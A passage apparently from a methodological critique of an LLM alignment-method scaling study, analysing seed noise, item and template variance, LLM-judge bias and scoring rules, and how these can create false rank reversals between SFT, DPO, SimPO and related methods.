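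Li then passed the seed to the sampler and retrained all five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The order of the methods stayed the same, but some scores moved a lot. SimPO fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%, which widened SFT's lead over it from 11.2 to 15.7 points. With the old scores, the swing between 1.5B and 7B would have been about 21 points instead of 25. (Li's text still gives the figure of 21.)

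The repair at 3B is less convincing. Under seed 42, DPO scored 16.45% and SimPO scored 6.90%, exactly as they did before the repair. No score at 1.5B stayed the same after the repair. Li may have carried over the old results, or the repair may not have taken effect in those two runs. DPO scored 12.43% under its other seed, so whether it ranks above KTO, which scored 15.31% in its only run, depends on the seed.

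Li did not repeat the 7B runs after the repair. Those runs used LoRA, which normally starts with some random values, so different seeds should have produced different models even with the data in a fixed order. The identical scores suggest that the seed did not affect LoRA's initial values either. Anyone who repeats the 7B experiment would have to check that the seed changes both the data order and the initial values.

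### Checking that a seed takes effect

Li recommends verifying that seeds work before relying on repeated runs. A few cheap checks would have caught the fault:

- Save the identifiers of the first few hundred training examples. Two seeds should give different lists, and the same seed should give the same list twice.
- If the method adds parameters, compare their values before the first training step.
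- In reinforcement learning, compare the first answers that the model samples.
- Compare the training loss after a hundred steps and a checksum of the final weights.
- Treat identical scores as a warning. If the true spread is 1.5 points, two independent runs get exactly the same number of GSM8K problems right about 1.5% of the time, and three runs do so about once in 4,000 times.

In a side experiment, Li trained 20 variants of DPO under five seeds each. For 12 of the variants, the final loss was identical in all five runs, which suggests that the runs produced the same model. Yet the accuracy of every variant has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. If the models are identical, it is unclear why their accuracies differ, since the evaluation involves no random sampling.

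### Estimating the spread from a few runs

If n runs score $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with an average of $\bar{x}$, the estimated standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

The standard deviation formula divides by n − 1 because the runs lie closer to their own average than to the true one. Dividing by n makes the result 18% smaller with three runs and 29% smaller with two. Li's figures for the supervised and preference methods were calculated with n. For SFT at 1.5B, the squared distances from the average add up to 1.045. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives 0.59, while dividing by 2 gives 0.72. SGRPO's published 0.57 was already calculated with n − 1, so the column in Li's main table mixes two formulas.

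A standard deviation from three runs is itself very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed with a true standard deviation σ, then $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Solving for σ gives the 95% interval

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two χ² values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of that distribution. For three runs they are 7.38 and 0.051, so the interval extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. With two runs it extends from 0.45 to 32 times, with five from 0.60 to 2.9 times, and with ten from 0.69 to 1.8 times.

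| Method and size | Scores by seed | Li's figure | With n − 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1.5B | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.38 to 4.5 |
| IPO, 1.5B | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 1.7 |
| KTO, 1.5B | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 1.1 to 14 |
| DPO, 1.5B | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.39 to 4.7 |
| SimPO, 1.5B | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 1.78 | 2.18 | 1.1 to 14 |
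| DPO, 3B | 16.45, 12.43 | 2.01 | 2.84 | 1.3 to 91 |

An upper limit of 91 points is absurd for a score that runs from 0 to 100, but it results from having only two runs. The DPO row at 1.5B shows that the width of these intervals matters in practice. In Li's experiment with 20 variants, ordinary DPO at the same size has a standard deviation of 2.27 over five seeds, three times the 0.75 from the repaired runs. There are doubts about that experiment, but 2.27 lies well within the interval for the repaired runs.

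Li calls IPO the most stable method, and its variance is about 64 times smaller than SimPO's. A ratio that large can easily occur between the smallest and largest of five variances, each from three runs, even when all the true variances are equal. By Hartley's test, a standard check for equal variances, the ratio would have to exceed about 200 to be significant at the 5% level.

The data can't distinguish the methods' noise levels, so it is reasonable to pool the methods. Combining the squared distances for all five, with ten degrees of freedom, gives a standard deviation of 1.46 points (interval 1.0 to 2.6). This interval is much tighter than that of any single row, but it depends on all five methods being equally noisy. The 15.7-point gap between SFT and SimPO at 1.5B then has a standard error from seeds of only about 1.2 points.

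Small samples also underestimate noise more often than they overestimate it. A standard deviation estimated from three runs falls below the true value 63% of the time. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning outside language models, warns of the same tendency. With three seeds, the confidence bands of its methods overlapped for most of training, so their order remained unresolved.

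If two methods train with the same seed and see the data in the same order, a lucky order may help both, so part of the noise can cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The relevant spread is then the standard deviation of these differences across seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, with a variant called VEPO on mathematics benchmarks. At 1.5B, the two methods had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points over three seeds. Independent errors of that size would give the difference a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, but VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which has a standard deviation of 0.17.

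Pairing runs by seed does not always reduce the noise in a comparison. In the OXRL study, SFT led SimPO at 1.5B by 17.1, 17.1 and 12.9 points across the three seeds. The standard deviation of these leads is 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 expected if the runs were independent.

### How large the spread is in other studies

Published figures for seed noise range from a few tenths of a point to about five points. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, for both DPO and a modified version. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between independent runs.

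Part of this range comes from what the score covers. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. On AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, the same runs scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6%, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Averaging over benchmarks removes a lot of noise, so a small spread in the overall score doesn't show that a ranking on a single benchmark is reliable.

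Changing the random seed can also reverse the ranking of two methods at a fixed model size. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on competition mathematics. With one attempt per problem, GRPO led by 0.1 and 0.5 points under two seeds and trailed by 1.0 under the third, so a study with one seed could have reported either method as the winner. When a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded, Cue-GRPO won under all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

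Safety scores can be just as unstable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. They trained five copies with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. A 9-point difference between two safety methods could therefore be due to the choice of seed.

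Fraser and colleagues also separated training noise from sampling noise. They measured training noise by testing each copy with random sampling turned off, and sampling noise by testing a single model five times with it turned on. A study that tests each trained model once with sampling turned on measures both kinds of noise together.

Results for other behaviours are mixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for cognitive biases varied more across three seeds than scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, did. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how far models agreed with Democratic positions after five kinds of post-training. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, and DPO generally reduced it. Pooling variances across methods can mislead if their noise differs this much.

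*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studies how far models act on beliefs about what earns reward. The spread among five fine-tuned models was small compared with the effects of interest, which were typically 0.3 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seed noise matters less for effects that large, but most gaps between alignment methods are much smaller.

### Noise that changes with model size

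Testing for a rank reversal requires estimates of the noise at both model sizes, but researchers often measure it only at the smaller one. Li suggests that training becomes less stable with scale, because DPO's scores varied more between runs at 3B than at 1.5B. The sample standard deviation (with the n − 1 formula) was 2.84 points across two runs at 3B and 0.75 points across three runs at 1.5B. If the true spreads were equal, a ratio at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence is weak. The 3B scores also depend heavily on whether the model used the required answer format.

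Other studies do not show a consistent trend. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the standard deviations at 7B were 0.44 for GRPO and 0.40 for VEPO, slightly below those at 1.5B. Scores also have little room to vary if a larger model gets nearly everything right under every seed.

For the 7B results in the OXRL study, one can only calculate how much noise would undermine them. If the spread at 7B were 1.5 points, as it was at 1.5B, the gap between two single runs would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT would then be about 4.5 standard errors, and its 2.0-point lead over DPO about one. The spread at 7B would have to exceed 3.3 points for the 9.4-point lead to fall within two standard errors of zero.

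That is above the pooled interval from 1.5B, but other training runs have varied that much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to train a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Before this test, they had spent weeks building five more training corpora to improve the score, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point range across seeds. Their model and task differ from Li's, so 4.4 is not an estimate for the OXRL runs, but the result shows that we can't simply assume the spread at 7B is below 3.3.

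### Can checkpoints replace repeated runs?

Repeating a large model's training run takes a lot of compute, but a single run produces many checkpoints without extra training. Heineman and colleagues tested whether the fluctuation between late checkpoints could replace the spread between seeds. They trained twenty 1B models from scratch, ten with different initial values and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared four kinds of noise: the spread from initial values, the spread from data order, the fluctuation over a whole training run, and the fluctuation over its final checkpoints.

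The first three correlated strongly with the last across benchmarks, with R² values of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.95. Benchmarks with noisy checkpoints were also the ones where seeds mattered most. Heineman and colleagues therefore used checkpoints to define their signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar{m}}{\text{SD of the final checkpoints} \,/\, \text{their mean}}$$

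where the $m$ are the final scores of models trained on different data and $\bar{m}$ is their average. This is the ratio whose correlation with decision accuracy was 0.79, so it accounts for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

The correlation justifies using checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but it does not show that the two spreads are equal. If seed noise were three times checkpoint noise on every benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but a standard error calculated from checkpoints would be a third of the correct size. A researcher could correct for this by measuring both kinds of noise in small models, but would have to assume that their ratio stays the same in larger ones.

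Fine-tuning gives further reasons for caution because the runs are short and many of them, including Li's, lower the learning rate towards zero at the end. The last checkpoints are then nearly the same model, even if another seed would have produced a different one. *What Broke & Why* therefore rejects checkpoint fluctuation as a basis for deciding how many seeds a claim needs, and accepts only the spread across independent runs. Heineman and colleagues' evidence comes from pretraining, so checkpoint fluctuation gives at best a lower bound on the noise in a comparison of alignment methods.

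### When runs fall into two clusters

The standard deviation is a good summary when runs scatter around one typical score, but sometimes they split into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied such splits with Qwen 2.5 models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, latest version February 2026). They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

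When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5B models formed two clusters. Models in one cluster scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Models in the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. If half the runs score 0% and half score 30%, the average is 15%, even though no run scored close to that. With the same data, the 1.5B models consistently scored around or above 25%.

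The clusters also appeared in the probability that the models gave to the correct answers, so they were not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. Hartigan's dip test, which compares the observed distribution with the closest single-peaked distribution, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). However, the setup involves more randomness than ordinary fine-tuning because it first destroys part of the model.

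When runs cluster into successes and failures, the average ranking of two methods can reverse without any change in how well successful runs score. Suppose method A always scores 70%, while method B scores 80% when training succeeds and 50% when it fails. If B succeeds half the time at the small size, its average is 65% and A leads by 5 points. If B succeeds 90% of the time at the large size, its average is 77% and B leads by 7 points. A successful run of B beats A by 10 points at both sizes, so the ranking reverses only because B fails less often at the large size.

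Whether this counts as a reversal in practice depends on the developer's budget. A developer who can train several models and keep the best would choose B at both sizes, while one who can train only one might prefer A at the small size. A study should therefore report the share of successful runs and their average score separately. Zhao and colleagues did this for a synthetic counting task, where the overall average fell over some ranges of model size even though the average of the successful runs kept rising.

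Two or three runs are too few to detect clusters. If a tenth of runs fail, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and the study will report a small standard deviation. When a run does fail, so few runs give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their low score came from an occasional collapse affecting roughly one run in three. In one run, 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. But one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

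The 25-point swing in the OXRL study comes mainly from SFT's small gain at 7B, which may also reflect noise. With one effective run, we can't tell whether SFT usually gains so little at that size or whether the run went unusually badly.

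## Noise from prompts, test items and graders

More runs at 7B would show how much the seed matters in the OXRL study, but every run would still use the same 1,319 problems and the same prompt format. The gap between two methods also depends on the benchmark's questions, the prompt format, the answers the model happens to sample, and who or what grades them.

### How the parts add up

If these influences act independently, their variances add. For a gap $\hat g$ measured at one scale point,

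$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{R\,n\,T\,K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{G}$$

where R is the number of runs per method, n the number of items, T the number of templates, K the number of answers sampled per item, and G the number of graders. Each σ² measures how much the gap varies, not the score. A difficult set of problems that costs both methods 5 points therefore doesn't matter. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, derives a longer version for the score of a single model, with extra terms for combinations such as an item that is hard only in one template.

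Repeating one part of an evaluation reduces only the noise terms that are divided by the number of those repeats, so adding seeds doesn't reduce the noise from test items. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, has confidence intervals that include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

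Adding test items does not reduce the noise from the choice of template or grader. Using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Messing calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge model and one template. These intervals contained the average over three judges and five templates about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data had narrowed the intervals around the result for one arbitrary choice of judge and template.

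### Test items and paired comparison

At 7B, SimPO scored 85.82% and DPO 83.85%, a gap of 1.97 points or 26 problems. If the two models had answered separate sets of n questions, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

which gives 1.40 points. The gap is then 1.4 standard errors from zero (z = 1.4), short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

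But both models answered the same questions, so most of the luck in the choice of questions affected both. A paired comparison takes the difference on each question, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. If d is the share of questions that only one of the two models got right and g is the gap, both as fractions, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

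Suppose d is 10%, or 132 problems. SimPO alone would then have solved 79 of them and DPO alone 53. The standard error falls to 0.87 points and z rises to 2.3. The same two scores can therefore count as significant or not, depending on d:

| Share answered differently | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| 15% | 1.07 | 1.9 |
| 26% (unrelated answers) | 1.40 | 1.4 |

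The 10% is an assumption, and the threshold is about 13%. Other studies give a rough idea of what to expect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which would be about 1.0 here, almost exactly at the threshold. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), six models of 6B to 7B parameters answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and pairing cut the standard error by only about a fifth, which would give a z of 1.8 here. However, those models came from different developers, while SimPO and DPO started from the same model and probably make more of the same mistakes. Li reports releasing all the raw evaluation outputs, so anyone with the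 two lists of answers can count the disagreements.

SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT doesn't need pairing, since even the unpaired error is only 1.5 points.

A paired test across items shows whether one trained model beats another on similar questions, but not whether one method beats the other, because training a new model with each method could change the result. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On the benchmark nq, more of these pairs differed significantly than expected by chance, and on HellaSwag fewer did.

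Whether item noise matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. SimPO got 26 more of these problems right than DPO, and that count has no sampling error from items. The error arises when the count is used to infer which model is better at school arithmetic in general.

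Sampled answers add to the noise when the test is small. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, Wang gives a paired standard error of about 4 points with one answer per problem, so a gap must reach 8 points to be significant. Averaging many answers per problem lowers the standard error to 1 or 2 points, so a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough. In the OXRL study, Li's models always output the most probable next token, so sampling adds no noise to the scores. The ranking might differ for a chatbot that samples its answers.

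#### Clustered items

Both formulas treat the questions as independent. Often they are not. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a safety test may contain ten variants of one dangerous request. A model that misreads the passage can lose all ten at once, so the ten questions carry less information than ten separate ones. The fix is to add up the differences within each cluster before squaring them:

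$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the methods on item i and $\bar d$ is its average. For clusters of equal size m, in which any two differences have a correlation of ρ, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. Ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2 give a factor of 1.7.

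In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the clustered standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one. Miller's 2024 paper on error bars for evaluations reported factors of up to 3 on real benchmarks, including MGSM, in which each arithmetic problem appears in several languages. These factors apply to single scores and may be smaller for the gap between two methods' scores, since a confusing passage usually hurts both methods.

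### Prompt templates

A template that lowers every model's score equally doesn't affect the gap between methods. The gap is affected by the method-by-prompt interaction, which is the extent to which a template helps one method more than another. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 2 points for each method and is independent between methods. With one template, the resulting error in the gap has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ points. Averaging over ten templates reduces it to $2.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.9$ points.

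An interaction between method and prompt template can create a false rank reversal if it changes with model size. Suppose method A truly leads method B by 2 points at both sizes, but the template requires a bare number, and the large model trained with A loses 5 points because it tends to add an explanation. The measured gaps are then +2 and −3, a reversal caused entirely by the template. More seeds and items would make the −3 more precise but would not remove the template's effect.

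An interaction that is the same at every model size is less of a problem, because it shifts all the gaps by the same amount. It can still produce a false reversal if the true gap narrows. For example, if the true gaps are +4 and +1, a template that lowers A's score by 2 points at both sizes gives measured gaps of +2 and −1.

#### How far rankings depend on wording

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) was one of the earlier papers to examine whether rewording the instructions changes model rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluating models with several prompts. Messing cites two other results from that year. Alzahrani and colleagues moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard by reordering the answer options, and Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point spread in accuracy from formatting alone.

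*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to the prompts of eight common benchmarks, such as typos, stray quotation marks and paraphrases, and checked that the questions kept their meaning. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change, so the rank correlations are more useful than this figure. Without worked examples in the prompt, Spearman's rho between the original and new rankings was 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Rankings were generally more stable with worked examples, which Li also used at 1.5B and 7B.

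Their results by model size are a reason for caution in studies of scale. The table shows each model's average accuracy loss across six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most harmful padding (stray characters before and after the prompt).

| Model | Loss from padding (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 |
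| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 |

In the Qwen family, the middle size was affected most, so a measurement at 4B would have predicted the result at 8B poorly. The two 70B Llama models differ by almost 4 points despite their equal size. These are worst cases, and an ordinary choice between two sensible templates should matter less. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit.

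Some researchers reply that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates. With fixed rules for matching answers, the rank correlation for four open models was 0.31. When a language model judged whether the answers were right, it rose to 0.92. The rules had rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, and how often that happened depended on the template. (With only four models, one swap changes the correlation a lot, so neither number is precise.)

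Messing ran into the same problem on MMLU. Across four templates, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompts explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth template lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran too long and were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Messing therefore treats templates as equivalent only if they keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring the same.

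If scoring explains most of the sensitivity to templates, better answer extraction would reduce the template term, but the gaps between methods in a study that keeps a strict scoring rule would still contain the full error. The OXRL study used such a rule and only one format per size, so the size of its method-by-prompt interaction is unknown. At 7B, the interaction's standard deviation would have to exceed about 3.3 points per method for template noise alone to bring SimPO's lead over SFT within two standard errors of zero.

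#### A budget for one gap

The next table combines the noise from prompt templates (assumed to be 2 points per method), test items (0.87 points, assuming the 10%), and seeds (2.1 points for a gap between two single runs, based on the spread between seeds at 1.5B).

| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| One run per method, one template, 1,319 items | 3.6 |
| Ten times as many items | 3.5 |
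| Ten runs per method | 3.0 |
| Ten templates | 2.4 |
| Ten runs per method and ten templates | 1.4 |

The totals are slightly too high because some answers change from run to run and are counted under both runs and items. Even so, SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B is about half a standard error under the first design, which Li used. If the template effects are this large, making the benchmark ten times larger would barely reduce the standard error.

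### Graders whose errors depend on the method

A program can mark GSM8K because every problem has one number as its answer. Whether a reply is harmful, honest or helpful takes a human or, more often, a language model used as a judge. Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers, $q_1$ the probability that the judge accepts an acceptable answer (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an unacceptable one (its specificity). The judge then accepts a share

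$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If the judge has the same error rates for both methods, the judged gap is the true gap multiplied by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$. A mediocre judge shrinks the gap, but the order stays the same as long as $J$ is positive. The order can reverse when the error rates differ between methods. In this made-up example, A is truly better by 5 points at both sizes, but the large model trained with B writes long, polished answers, and the judge accepts more of its bad answers.

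| Method and size | Truly acceptable | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78.00% |
| B, small | 75% | 95% | 10% | 73.75% |
| A, large | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78.00% |
| B, large | 75% | 95% | 40% | 81.25% |

The judged gap goes from +4.25 to −3.25. Error rates that change only with model size can also contribute to a reversal. Suppose the judge always gives B a 2-point bonus, and J falls from 0.85 at the small size to 0.3 at the large one because the answers become harder to assess. A's true 5-point lead then appears as +2.25 at the small size and −0.5 at the large one.

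According to the UK's AI Security Institute, models used as graders tend to favour longer outputs and models of their own family. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap judges but none in the most capable ones, so each judge needs its own test. The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an equivalent rewording changed which answer GPT-4o-mini preferred on 2 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 3 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the effect exists.

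*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which judges reversed the order of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by the answer key. Two judges without the key scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen, with confidence intervals far from zero. Both judges barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J of 0.09 and 0.18) but did better with Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). One judge was a Gemma model, so a preference for its own family can't explain the reversal. Averaging the two judges wouldn't have restored the correct order, because they erred in the same direction. A larger G reduces grader noise only to the extent that the graders' biases differ.

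#### Checking the judge against human labels

If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for θ, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat J}$$

Reusing error rates measured only on the small models can make estimates for larger models less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. For the large B model in the example, the small-scale rates give 83.8%, which is further from the true 75% than the uncorrected 81.25%. Fiedler found the same problem in practice, where shared error rates made the two wrong biology gaps even worse, at −33.0 and −21.8 points.

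The human labels therefore have to cover every method at every scale point, and the labellers should not know which method produced an answer. For each combination, the evaluator then calculates the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals, and checks whether J differs between the methods. An interval for the difference that includes zero does not justify using shared rates. Fiedler's intervals included zero on the mathematics questions, yet the correction with shared rates gave Qwen a clear lead even though the two models were almost exactly equal.

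How many labels this takes depends on how they are used. Take 400 labelled answers from the large B model, and assume the judge has also scored a very large number of others. The formula above gives B's score with a standard error of about 2.8 points, because it magnifies the uncertainty in both error rates. The human labels alone, without any judge, would do better at 2.2. A more efficient estimator, PPI++, starts from the human average and adjusts it by how the judge's scores on all the answers differ from its scores on the labelled ones:

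$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The weight λ shrinks towards zero for a poor judge, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate. In the example, this weighting reduces the error to about 1.7 points. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ recovered the right sign but overestimated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 14 points, so it does not fully correct for a judge this bad.

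### A crossed design and its analysis

In a crossed design, every method at every size answers the same items in the same templates, and the same graders mark all the answers. Item difficulty, template difficulty and the graders' general strictness then cancel in each gap. What is left can be estimated with a mixed-effects model. At one scale point, the score of method m on item i in template t and run r is

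$$y_{mitr} = \mu_m + a_i + b_t + c_{mi} + d_{mt} + e_{mr} + \varepsilon_{mitr}$$

The averages $\mu_m$ are fixed effects, the quantities a study wants to compare, and the gap is $\mu_A - \mu_B$. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a population and describes by their variances. The terms $a_i$ and $b_t$ are the difficulty of an item and a template for everyone. An item that suits one method goes into $c_{mi}$, a template that suits one method into $d_{mt}$, and the luck of a training run into $e_{mr}$. In the widely used R package lme4, this is

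`score ~ method + (1|item) + (1|template) + (1|method:item) + (1|method:template) + (1|run)`

where every training run needs its own label. For several sizes, `method * size` replaces `method`, and each random effect except the run gets a second version that can differ between sizes. The term `(1|method:size:template)`, for instance, captures the kind of template that hurts one method only in large models. Judges are a special case. A study usually picks two or three on purpose, so it makes more sense to report the gap for each than to treat them as a random sample.

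Leaving out a random effect can waste data or overstate the precision. Mandujano Reyes first fitted the MMLU-Pro scores with a random effect for the subject but none for the question. The standard error of a gap was 1.57 points, about as large as without pairing. Adding a random effect for the question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests. Omitting `(1|method:template)` overstates the precision, because the model then treats thousands of answers from one template as independent evidence.

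Right-or-wrong scores also violate the model's assumption of normally distributed errors, so Mandujano Reyes recommends checking the result with a logistic version, which models the probability of a correct answer, or with a rank-based test. The software can also fail unnoticed. In one of his simulations, it set the cluster variances to zero, as if the questions were independent.

The statistical model can't estimate the effect of anything the experiment didn't vary. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across many languages, leaves out its three-way interaction because it had only one observation per combination, so the interaction couldn't be distinguished from residual noise. The OXRL study has the same problem at 7B. It ran each method once, with one template, so SimPO's average performance, the luck of its run and its fit with the template can't be separated.

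Templates are the quickest of these to add. An evaluation in the OXRL study took between 5 and 30 minutes, while training a 7B model took at least five and a half hours. Evaluating a model on ten templates would therefore take no longer than one extra training run. A variance estimated from three templates is as unreliable as one from three seeds, so ten is a reasonable minimum for measuring the interaction and not just averaging over it.

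## How the choice of metric creates or hides reversals and jumps

Seeds, items and prompts add noise to a score, but the scoring rule determines what the score measures. The OXRL study ranked its methods by strict match, which accepts an answer only in the required format. An appendix also reports scores under flexible extraction, which takes the answer from wherever it appears. Both rules are applied to the same outputs, so any difference between the two rankings comes from the scoring alone.

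### The OXRL ranking under a second rule

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 1.5B columns come from runs done before Li fixed the seed fault. SimPO's strict score fell by almost 5 points after the fix, so the flexible gaps at 1.5B are approximate.

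At 1.5B, both answer-extraction rules put the methods in the same order. At 7B, switching rules drops SimPO from first place to fourth and puts DPO first. Kendall's tau between the two sizes rises from −0.8 to −0.2, because SimPO now trails DPO, IPO and KTO at both sizes. SFT still comes last at 7B, but SimPO's lead over it shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7, or nine problems out of 1,319. The other 8.7 points come from the way the software extracted the answers.

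The evidence is stronger for the reversal between SFT and DPO. SFT leads by 5.8 points at 1.5B and trails by 4.7 at 7B, which is about two standard errors if the seed noise at 7B is similar to that at 1.5B.

Li attributes the inversion to scale in the abstract but to format compliance in the discussion, and claims there that methods without a frozen reference model learn the format best. The two explanations are compatible, since larger models might respond differently to training on format. But of the five preference and fine-tuning methods at 7B, only SimPO was designed to drop the reference model from a preference loss, so the claim about reference models depends on one effective run of one method.

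In the table, SimPO's flexible-extraction score at 7B is 4.9 points lower than its strict-match score. This could not happen if flexible extraction accepted the right answer wherever it appeared. On at least 64 problems, the model must have given the right number in the required format while flexible extraction picked a different one. Perhaps the model kept writing after its final answer and the software took a later number. The released outputs would show whether this happened.

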